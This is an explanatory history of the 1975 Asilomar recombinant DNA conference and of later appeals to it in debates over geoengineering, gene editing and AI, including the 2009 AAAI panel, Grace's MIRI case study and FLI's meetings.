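# The "Asilomar moment" in debates about AI

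## What happened at Asilomar in 1975

The International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The technique was only a few years old, and nobody knew whether bacteria carrying such DNA could spread disease. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists had asked colleagues worldwide to hold off certain recombinant DNA experiments. The participants at Asilomar had to decide whether to end this voluntary moratorium, and on what terms. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards, which would be stricter where the risk seemed greater.

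People in other fields have since asked for "an Asilomar" of their own. They often have in mind the standard story, in which scientists saw a danger, paused, met, agreed on rules and went on safely. That story omits a patent application and the several years of public quarrel that followed the meeting.

### From a shelved experiment to the 1974 letter

The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University planned but never finished. Berg, a biochemist, was studying simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early lots of polio vaccine. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to attach SV40 genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and put it into *E. coli*. The bacteria would then have copied the virus's genes in bulk for study. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut.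 When Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the years after the meeting, so he took part in the events he describes.

Berg at first saw no real danger, but after asking others, he told his group that autumn to postpone putting the virus genes into bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg and about eighty others argued over the hazards until midnight. Mertz's doubts went beyond safety. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she was uneasy about genetic engineering as such. By June 1972 she had joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid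 in a test tube. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried it in *E. coli*, she answered that she had sterilised the material instead.

Berg also wanted scientists to discuss tumour viruses in general. About 100 scientists, nearly all American, did so at Asilomar in January 1973, two years before the famous meeting. The organisers made no effort to invite the press. The participants found no evidence that any known virus had caused a human cancer, and they outlined precautions for people working with suspect viruses. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily. Fredrickson notes that the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

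Meanwhile the technique was getting much easier. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, had shown that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these bond to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used EcoRI to join plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the hybrid. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, then pressed the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to form a committee on the problem.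 They also agreed to publish the request.

The Academy gave the job to Berg. By the time his committee met, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974, the matter looked more urgent. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer, without Berg's knowledge, to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied that too. Other laboratories were asking for the plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that some of them planned the sort of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

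In July 1974, the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 experiments would create new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics. Type 2 experiments would join DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself inside a cell. The signatories asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to put other animal DNA into bacterial plasmids or viruses. They also requested an NIH advisory committee to write guidelines and an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that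 some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

The moratorium covered only two types of experiment, and nobody had the power to enforce it, but it seems to have held. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, describes research around the world as officially or unofficially on hold until the meeting. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent out a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his own Type 1 work and arguing for tighter limits. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wrote to *Nature* to complain of the Americans' pompous tone. A word dropped from the journal's printed version of the moratorium had led him to think that they were banning his long-standing research.

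Stanford, meanwhile, was trying to patent the technique. Niels Reimers of the university's technology licensing office had read in the *New York Times* that bacteria with added genes might one day make insulin. He persuaded Cohen to pursue a patent, and Cohen submitted an invention disclosure on 24 June 1974, a month before *Science* printed the letter that he and Boyer had signed. Stanford filed the application in November. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had co-written the key papers, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. According to Yi, Berg knew of the application and feared that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. Stanford's biochemists worried about how seeking a patent would look while the university's scientists were telling everyone else to go slow. Most people in the field learned of the application only after the meeting.

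### Four days in February

Berg settled the guest list himself. Counts of who came vary. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson gives about 90 Americans, 60 foreigners and 16 journalists, and prints a list of about 160 names, which does not include Mertz. Distillations reports more than 140 scientists. The organisers' figure is probably the best, since they ran the meeting and reported on it to the Academy, but on any count most of the participants were molecular biologists. A few people came from companies such as Merck and General Electric, and four lawyers attended. The journalists could attend everything, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

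David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, opened the meeting by setting aside two subjects, military uses and the genetic alteration of human beings, the latter because its ethics and politics might obscure the technical discussion. The organisers had briefly considered inviting the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, who would have raised the wider questions. When one of them asked him about possible risks, he proposed discussing eugenics and who controls the direction of research. They did not invite him. The historian Matthew Cobb, in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, counts the weapons threat among the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting.

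On the third morning, participants received a written objection to all this, *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*. Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote it on behalf of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists from the Boston area. Several of the signatories were molecular biologists or bacterial geneticists, and Jonathan Beckwith had led the first team to isolate a gene. They wrote that decisions of this kind "must not be made without public participation", and they did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

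Technical talks and reports from three working groups took up most of the first three days, and the groups disagreed about how much caution was enough. The group on plasmids and bacterial viruses proposed a long and strict classification. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now called for an end to the moratorium without any such restrictions, and Singer stood up to ask what had changed in six months. In the animal-virus group's two-page report, all but one member thought that existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. The exception, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, wrote a minority report on the second page, arguing that researchers should wait until they had safer organisms to work with. A day later the group issued an amended, unanimous report that moved some way towards his position.

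On the second afternoon, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted an idea that helped the participants agree. Until then they had mostly discussed physical containment, such as hoods and sealed rooms. Brenner argued for biological containment as well, in which researchers cripple the bacterium, or the plasmid or virus that carries the new DNA into it, so that it cannot survive outside the laboratory. An escape would then do little harm. Some participants worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer carrier virus on paper.

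The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, through government and the law. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their rules. "They put the fear of God into the audience," Berg recalled. Time called the session a calculated shock treatment that worked. Fredrickson similarly thought the scientists united because they wanted to show that they could finish what they had begun. They had come to Asilomar out of concern for safety, and fear of what others might impose helped get them to a vote.

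The organising committee stayed up that night to write a provisional statement, and on the last morning the participants went through it in some disorder. Brenner forced an early show of hands on the proposition "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", which passed overwhelmingly. The participants argued over the details until the lunch bell, and Berg then called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording, and four or five people, including Watson, voted against. The published text differs slightly from the one they voted on, because the organisers redrafted it to reflect the discussion and later written comments. The Academy approved it on 20 May, and it appeared in *Science* in June.

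### Matching an experiment to its containment

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) started from the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels. Minimal-risk work needed only the habits of a good clinical laboratory, such as wearing coats, not eating or smoking, and disinfecting promptly. Low-risk work added limited access, a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for any step likely to create a mist. Moderate-risk work called for gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and rooms under negative pressure to keep air from flowing out. High-risk work required people to enter through air locks, change their clothes, and shower on leaving. Moderate- and high-risk work also required organisms weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the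 laboratory.

Mertz's shelved experiment shows how this worked. Suppose a researcher in the summer of 1975 wanted to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli*. The precautions depended first on the source of the DNA. For DNA from an animal virus, such as SV40, Berg and colleagues prescribed a moderate-risk laboratory, along with a bacterium and a carrier shown to grow poorly outside it. If the researcher instead purified one stretch of the virus's DNA and showed that it could not turn cells cancerous, existing carriers were acceptable, still in a moderate-risk laboratory. That work could move to a low-risk laboratory once safer carriers became available. Work with Morrow's frog DNA, which was pure and had a known, harmless function, could start in a low-risk laboratory with existing carriers.

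Pollack had wanted the experiment stopped in 1971, and the 1974 moratorium covered it. In 1975 it became permissible under certain conditions, but it had to wait for suitable crippled strains, which the organisers expected "in the near future".

The conference deferred three kinds of experiment: copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA able to make products that might harm people, animals or plants. The organisers called their estimates of risk "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them both up and down. They admitted that they knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and they were restricting many of the experiments that would let them find out.

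### The NIH guidelines and the public dispute

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. This gave the scientists' agreement a force the moratorium had lacked, since the NIH was a major funder of the field. While the permanent rules were being drafted, Science for the People complained to the committee that the NIH's mailings were incomplete and that it had dismissed many criticisms. At a public hearing, Curtiss warned that people might think the scientists writing the rules had a stake in them, and he urged the NIH to consult more widely. The agency issued the permanent guidelines on 23 June 1976, largely as its scientific experts had recommended.

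The guidelines did not bind privately funded research, and even university researchers did not always follow them. In 1977 it came out that a UCSF laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene had used a plasmid before the NIH certified it. Yi attributes this to a researcher confusing "approved" with "certified".

Public alarm grew after Asilomar, though many of the scientists had left thinking that they had calmed it. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wondered in the press whether its scientists might make a monster. The city council held hearings that ran past midnight, then declared a three-month moratorium. It also set up a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who visited the laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On the board's advice, Cambridge became the first city to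 legislate on recombinant DNA, in effect writing the NIH guidelines into local law. Other towns took up the question. In Congress, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for violations, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission with a majority of non-scientists. By 1977 Watson was saying that scientists should be ashamed of their own moratorium. Berg, asked on television whether he regretted having spoken up, said that it had been right at the time and that he did not know what he would do if he had to do it again.

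The fears then eased, mostly because of new evidence. At a conference in Falmouth in 1977, scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Anderson and others had argued much the same at Asilomar, but the debate there moved too fast for anyone to absorb the calculations. The NIH did not substantially change the rules until the end of 1978. When Fredrickson wrote in 1991, the NIH guidelines still governed the work in the United States and still contained parts of the Asilomar agreement.

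### Nine features of the 1975 meeting

Anyone who holds up Asilomar as a model has to choose among the nine facts above. Readers can use them as a checklist to compare later appeals to Asilomar with the 1975 meeting.

1. A moratorium on certain experiments came first. Eleven scientists requested it in July 1974, and it lasted until the vote of 27 February 1975.
2. The people doing the work called it. Boyer and Cohen signed the letter, and Baltimore, another signatory, put aside polio studies of his own that used the technique.
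3. The organisers limited the agenda to safety, and left weapons and human genetic alteration off it. Baltimore announced both exclusions in the opening session.
4. Attendance was by invitation and mostly scientific, with journalists present. The organisers counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media.
5. Lawyers spoke on liability, and participants feared legislation. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, warned the meeting about strict recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".
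6. The organisers graded risks and matched them to containment. Their four levels ran from ordinary laboratory hygiene to air locks and compulsory showers.
7. A funder that could enforce the rules adopted them. The NIH committee did so the day after the conference, for all federally supported laboratories.
8. Public disputes, local action and bills in Congress followed, and the NIH later relaxed the rules. Distillations counts 16 separate bills by 1978, the year in which the first substantial relaxation came.
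9. Stanford filed a patent application on the technique before the meeting. It did so in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, and named two signatories of the July letter as the inventors.

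## How the meeting became a general term, and its first uses for AI (2002 to 2015)

In 2002 the biochemist Gregory Petsko published a column titled "An Asilomar moment" in *Genome Biology*. He credited the phrase to another scientist, David Galas, and applied it to fears of bioterrorism, although Baltimore had taken weapons off the agenda in the opening session of the 1975 meeting. By 2015 people had also used the name for synthetic biology, climate engineering, gene editing and AI.

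### From a place name to a kind of event

Some of the original participants had gone back to Asilomar in 2000. In an opinion piece carried by the Genetic Literacy Project, one of the four non-scientists at the 1975 meeting recalled bringing many of its leaders together there with historians, ethicists, social scientists and government officials. They discussed whether scientists could still reach an outcome like that of 1975, and whether they should want to. The consensus was that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had limited it to safety.

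A few years later, the name was turning into a common noun. *Synthetic Biology*, a feature that appeared almost 30 years after the conference, asks, "Is it now time for another Asilomar?" Synthetic biologists, who rewire cells to do things that cells cannot do in nature, generally agreed that they urgently needed to talk more about the risks. According to the feature, the biologists of 1975 adopted safety measures "to prevent abuses of the new techniques", but those measures actually dealt with accidents.

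Climate researchers even met at the same conference centre. In March 2010, nearly 200 experts spent five days there discussing climate intervention, or geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting more sunlight back into space. People at the time called the meeting Asilomar 2.0. The organisers wanted guidelines that would reduce the risks of experiments. Their final report, published that November, made five recommendations, covering collective benefit, responsibility and liability, open and cooperative research, repeated evaluation, and public involvement and consent. These were much more general than the 1975 statement, which a biologist could use to work out what kind of laboratory a given experiment needed.

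In *Self-Governance for Climate Engineering Research*, Schäfer and Low examined the claim that scientists could manage climate engineering research themselves. Supporters cited recombinant DNA as a success, but Schäfer and Low doubted that a focus on technical risk would be enough. *Asilomar moments* (Schäfer and Low, 2014) argued that even a small field test with negligible physical effects needs additional governance, because people's concerns go well beyond the effects of a single experiment. Science for the People had similarly objected in 1975 to biologists settling a public matter among themselves.

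Gene editing brought the phrase back to biology. In March 2015, 18 signatories wrote to *Science* calling for open discussion of CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, and especially of changes to human DNA that later generations would inherit. According to *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (McElheny, 2015), the letter itself created a new Asilomar moment, before anyone had held a conference or agreed on any rules. McElheny, a journalist who had covered molecular biology since the early 1960s, wrote that the events around Asilomar had made for a precarious time in the life sciences, and warned that irrationality could derail the new debate too.

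In 1975 Baltimore had also excluded the genetic alteration of human beings from the agenda. Between them, Petsko's column and the gene-editing letter had now applied the name Asilomar to both subjects he excluded. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, treats those exclusions as a reason not to copy the meeting at all. Berg had written in 2008 that Asilomar let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". The essay objects that this assumes a right to push research to its limits, with restraint only where scientists can define a technical risk. Berg and his critics agreed that the narrow agenda had shaped the result but disagreed about whether that was good.

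### Greely's attempt at a definition

In the spring of 2015, Hank Greely, who directed Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, defined an Asilomar as "a process in which scientists call for a moratorium in their research" until a meeting can try to sort out the issues. The definition appeared in *On Asilomars*, a blog post that he described as very lightly researched. He began the post thinking that only the 1975 conference qualified, but then came across the 2010 climate meeting and counted that too.

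The climate meeting does not fit Greely's definition very well. As far as he could tell, nobody there had expressly called for a moratorium on research. In February 2015 a committee of the US National Research Council strongly discouraged using sunlight reflection to cool the planet, but it recommended careful research on the method. Greely had been ready to call this a "semi-Asilomar", a pause on use while safety research continued. He counted it as a full Asilomar after learning that some of the people involved had met at Asilomar, so the location seems to have mattered more to him than the definition.

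Greely was stricter with cases that had no meeting at Asilomar. Scientists had almost universally denounced cloning as a way to make human babies, but he recalled no formal call for a moratorium and no meeting to define the issues, so he classed it as a "partial" Asilomar. In October 2014 the US government had suspended funding for some "gain of function" research, which gives viruses new abilities. Greely called this only a "kind of" Asilomar because the government had imposed the pause. He thought two more might be on the way, one over gene editing and the other over sending messages to possible alien civilisations. 28 people active in that second field wanted to hold back such messages until there was worldwide agreement.

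Greely's list did not include AI. His definition required a meeting and the first two of the nine features: a moratorium, called by the researchers themselves. It did not require the scientists to agree on any rules or a funder to enforce them. Greely admitted that a couple of examples could not show whether the process worked.

*Nature* did mention AI that year, in an editorial called "After Asilomar", part of which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced. "After Asilomar" said that "no scientific controversy is complete without calls for an 'Asilomar-like' conference", and listed debates on AI, autonomous weapons, geoengineering and gene editing in which people had held up the 1975 meeting as a useful model. Its summary of the meeting was close to the standard story. It said that people saw the meeting as the first time science had regulated itself, and that the meeting had effectively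 kept government out and calmed public fears. The hearings in Cambridge and the bills in Congress are hard to reconcile with those last two claims.

### The AAAI panel of 2009

AI researchers had already held a meeting at Asilomar with the 1975 meeting in mind. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match human abilities, whether people might lose control of them, and whether research guidelines would be worthwhile. The AAAI lists 25 panel members, nearly all computer scientists.

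After several months of email and telephone calls, the panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. The AAAI dates the meeting to 21 and 22 February. The *New York Times* put it on 25 February, a Wednesday, but *New Scientist* described a weekend meeting, so the AAAI's dates are probably right. The AAAI names 19 people in the group photograph. The AI researchers met in private, unlike the biologists of 1975, who had let journalists in.

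That August, the chairs explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked its association with the 1975 meeting. They shared the biologists' general aim of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and digestible as theirs. "However, the symbolism stops there," they added. The biologists had met during a moratorium and urgently needed to deal with a fast-moving technique, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought that the sense of urgency about AI came from non-experts, and the chairs mentioned a book and a forthcoming film, both called *The Singularity Is Near*.

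"Singularity" here means a point at which machines improve themselves, or build better successors, so quickly that people can no longer keep up. It overlaps with the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. One of the panel's three subgroups considered these ideas and was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control, though some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better and work out how likely it was. The subgroup also favoured more research on how to check what complex systems might do, and suggested that scientists reach out to the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The AI researchers wanted to reassure people about a danger already familiar from films, whereas Berg's committee had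 gone public in 1974 to warn of one that most people had never heard of.

The other two subgroups considered nearer-term problems. One recommended work on privacy, on handing control back and forth between people and machines, and on systems that could explain their reasoning. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software able to study a person for a long time and then act in secret. The third considered who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly and unforeseen damage, and what it would mean for machines to display feelings they did not have. The AI researchers treated liability, which had frightened the biologists on their third evening, as a topic for further study, and they recommended involving legal scholars, ethicists and psychologists.

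Panel members presented their findings on 15 July 2009, in an hour-long session at IJCAI (2009), the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in Pasadena. They all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle. In *Smart machines*, an article for *New Scientist*, Campbell (2009) reported that their estimates of how long it might take ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Campbell wrote that the panel had drawn inspiration from the 1975 Asilomar meeting, but that AI was already in use, in robot vacuum cleaners and in systems that helped lifeguards spot drowning swimmers, whereas in 1975 nobody had yet put recombinant DNA to practical use.

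Other coverage made the meeting sound more like its predecessor. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), a front-page story in the New York Times, reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, and that they had "purposefully evoked" the 1975 meeting by choosing the site. It said they generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences, but it also mentioned that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory. That idea recalls the containment rules of 1975 and does not appear in the chairs' report. Berg told the newspaper that scientists should engage the public before the two sides became entrenched, as he thought they had over genetically modified food.

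The story lost more of its qualifications as it spread. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* said the scientists hoped to set guidelines like those of 1975, but the chairs had proposed research and public outreach, not guidelines. The article also credited the 1975 conference with Berg's Nobel Prize, which he won for his research. It did include a doubter, the investor Chris Dixon, who wrote that the AI researchers he knew were embarrassed by their lack of progress. Horvitz and Selman said nearly the same thing in their report.

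*The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compared the *Times* article to bad science fiction. The blogger had talked to one of the panellists, David McAllester, who said that computers could out-think people within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. McAllester had chaired the subgroup that recommended reassuring the public, so the panel was less united than its interim report suggests.

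The reassurance drew criticism too. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, written the following year, quotes the outreach proposal as an example of experts trying to soothe a public that had reason to be afraid. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were at last learning to see. He also described the 2009 meeting as modelled on the 1975 one, but left out the reservations that he and Horvitz had stated at the time.

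Horvitz followed up the panel with a research programme. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he explained that the panel's questions would not be easy to address in a single setting. Stanford agreed to host a study that would last a century and produce a report every five years. He listed the loss of control of AI among its topics. He also asked whether anxiety about AI might slow or shut down valuable research, a worry that would have extended to a moratorium, and he argued that people were already dying because of delays in putting AI to use in medicine.

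### Grace's case study

None of these people had tested the comparison in any detail. In July 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, published an attempt to do so, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). Katja Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, asked how similar the 1975 conference was to efforts then under way to prepare for AI, how successful it had been, and what else people trying to reduce risks could learn from it. She interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church, and drew heavily on Sheldon Krimsky's history of the controversy.

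Grace wanted to know whether work on AI safety was unrealistically ambitious, and she did not assume that Asilomar was a good model. She discussed with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, what made such work look unpromising to him, and settled on six characteristics. If an earlier effort had shared these characteristics and still succeeded, they would be weaker reasons to doubt the work on AI.

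| Handicap | Did the 1975 effort share it? | Comparison with AI safety in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is unlike earlier ones | Partly | AI seemed more novel |
| Few eminent scientists are concerned | No | AI researchers rarely led the work |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Neither was clearly simpler |
| The solution is useful only if the danger is real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Hard to compare |
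| There is little feedback on whether the effort is working | Yes | Hard to compare |
| Work begins 15 years or more before the expected danger | No | The greatest difference |

Grace found evidence both that the risks were novel and that they were not. Researchers were making organisms that had never existed, by moving genes between species that could not exchange them naturally. Nature produces few very dangerous organisms, but nobody could be sure that a new process would also produce few. On the other hand, people already knew what could happen when a species arrived on a new continent, and biologists had plenty of experience with mutant bacteria, which tended to be feeble. If someone did create a new disease, doctors would probably handle it with familiar measures such as gloves and quarantine. There were no such familiar measures for the feared effects of AI, which included complete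 unemployment and government by non-humans.

The evidence on timing was more one-sided. Baltimore told Grace that participants had spent little time on dangers more than about five years away, because the experiments already possible kept them busy. Berg remembered discussing long-term benefits, but not long-term risks. Church, who was not at the meeting but entered the field at about that time, also doubted that anyone there had worried much about dangers decades ahead. As far as Grace could tell, even the experiments that the participants deferred were already possible. The participants expected the risks to look smaller as evidence came in, which gave them little reason to prepare for worse ones later. The nearest exception was a working group that warned about military uses and recommended an international treaty to ban them, although the organisers had excluded the subject.

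Grace also did not find that anyone had worked on the problem in advance. Baltimore knew of nobody who had predicted the efficient new methods for joining DNA, and he thought he would have known. So Asilomar was not an example of people studying a danger many years ahead and benefiting from that work when the danger arrived. MIRI most needed that kind of example, because most work on AI risk in 2015 dealt with dangers at least 15 years away.

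The other clear difference was that prominent molecular biologists had led the Asilomar effort, while the people leading the work on AI risk were mostly not AI researchers. Krimsky had written that the list of signatories to the 1974 letter read like a *Who's Who* of molecular biology, and three of the conference's five organisers went on to win Nobel Prizes. Not everyone agreed with them. Boyer later called the conference "a nightmare", and Cohen remembered scientists being afraid to speak their minds.

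### Whether the 1975 effort did any good

Grace's second question was harder, because the danger turned out to be close to non-existent. She did not think this alone made the biologists wrong, since it can be reasonable to take precautions against an unlikely disaster, and few of them had said that harm was more likely than not. Scientists still disagreed about whether the participants should have known better in 1975. Grace found no strong evidence either way but leaned slightly towards the biologists, because most relevant scientists at the time had thought the concern worth acting on.

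The steps they took mostly achieved their immediate aims, and even companies followed the NIH rules voluntarily. But the weakened bacteria that laboratories developed proved hardier than their makers had believed.

Grace also considered whether the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. She imagined organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that cut the chance of an outbreak by half. These would prevent half the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism could destroy civilisation, they would delay the end by only about a month. The value of containment therefore depends on how bad one escape would be. She suggested that someone could study how often harmless organisms had escaped from laboratories after 1975, but did not do so herself.

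She also asked what would have happened if the experiments had looked more dangerous to the participants. They could have moved many experiments into a stricter category, and they did defer a few altogether. She was much less sure that they would have stopped a large part of their field. Many participants wanted to keep regulators away and get back to work, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever constrain science. This matters for anyone who cites Asilomar as proof that scientists can halt dangerous research. The moratorium lasted for months, and the scientists who accepted it expected to resume most of their experiments.

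Some of the benefits had little to do with recombinant DNA. Fast progress had drawn in scientists who had never learned to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. The new rules forced them to learn. Berg thought that the openness of the process had won public trust. The scientists also got flexible rules, which they had largely written themselves, instead of federal legislation. Grace noted that whether this was good for anyone else depends on who ought to regulate research. Baltimore saw a possible drawback in that worry about engineered weapons had probably distracted people from natural ones, which he still considered the more promising choice for an attacker.

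### Grace's lessons and their limits

For her third question, Grace collected explanations of why the process had gone as it did. Informal pressure, such as Pollack's telephone call and the moratorium, had achieved a great deal, and funders' support mattered later. Berg thought it helped to have so many journalists in the room, because the public could not then accuse the scientists of settling things in secret. He also valued the time spent on science because it kept people engaged.

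Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the meeting worked because it stuck to scientific questions, the same explanation participants gave at the reunion in 2000. They did not think such a conference suited stem-cell research, where people disagreed mainly about ethics. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that scientists would find a voluntary agreement harder to reach in 2015 than in 1975, because their fields had grown and they faced more competition and commercial pressure. Each of these points is a reason to doubt that AI researchers could easily repeat the exercise, though Grace did not draw that conclusion.

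She was frank about the weaknesses of the process. The people best qualified to attend were also those who would benefit most if the research continued. Berg, Watson and Singer had all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack said he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if his own work had been at stake. The organisers had also hoped to avoid a vote.

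Grace concluded that Asilomar was closely analogous to work on AI safety in many respects, but not in its support from eminent scientists or in how early people acted. These two differences may matter more than all the similarities. Berg's committee could get a moratorium partly because its members led the field and the experiments they feared were only months away. The case study therefore gives some hope to people dealing with a novel and uncertain danger, but little if they are trying to act 15 years early without the support of the field's leaders.

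Her history has minor errors and an omission, but they don't undermine the main comparison. She calls Cohen a Nobel laureate, apparently confusing him with a biochemist of the same name, and she writes that the moratorium delayed three types of experiment, when the 1974 letter asked scientists to defer only two. Her discussion of commercial involvement leaves out Stanford's patent application, which would have strengthened her point about mixed motives.

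She wrote that Asilomar could add only "one data point" on questions such as how well social pressure enforces burdensome rules. She described many of her judgements about what had mattered as subjective, and said she could not guarantee that they were accurate or relevant. She also warned against reading much into the fact that the moratorium, the conference and the guidelines achieved their immediate aims, because she had picked them out afterwards for their importance.

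## The 2017 conference on AI held at Asilomar

In January 2017, eighteen months after MIRI published her case study, Grace attended the Beneficial AI 2017 conference at Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised it. FLI's president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. The participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, which FLI published as the Asilomar AI Principles.

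The 2017 conference had less in common with the 1975 meeting than readers might assume from the shared venue, and its organisers said very little about 1975. Even so, it is outwardly the closest anyone in AI has come to repeating that meeting. Invited experts spent several days at the same conference centre and left with an agreed text.

### The Puerto Rico meeting of 2015

FLI had held its first conference two years earlier, from 2 to 5 January 2015, in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* reports that roughly 70 researchers attended. According to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a CRASSH blog post from the University of Cambridge, FLI ran the meeting with the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded it.

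Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, recalls that he wanted to move the conversation about AI safety "from worrying to working", so that researchers would stop arguing over how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once. He also explains why FLI banned reporters from the Puerto Rico meeting, where it also imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. A few months earlier, Elon Musk had spent an hour at MIT talking about space, then answered a student's question about AI with the phrase "we are summoning the demon", and most of the press reported only that. Berg, by contrast, thought that the presence of journalists had helped in 1975.

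At the end of the meeting Musk announced a large donation to AI safety research, which came to $10 million. He had nearly backed out the week before, worried that a research programme might create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers carry on while paying lip service to safety. About 300 teams applied, asking for some $100 million in total, and 37 won grants.

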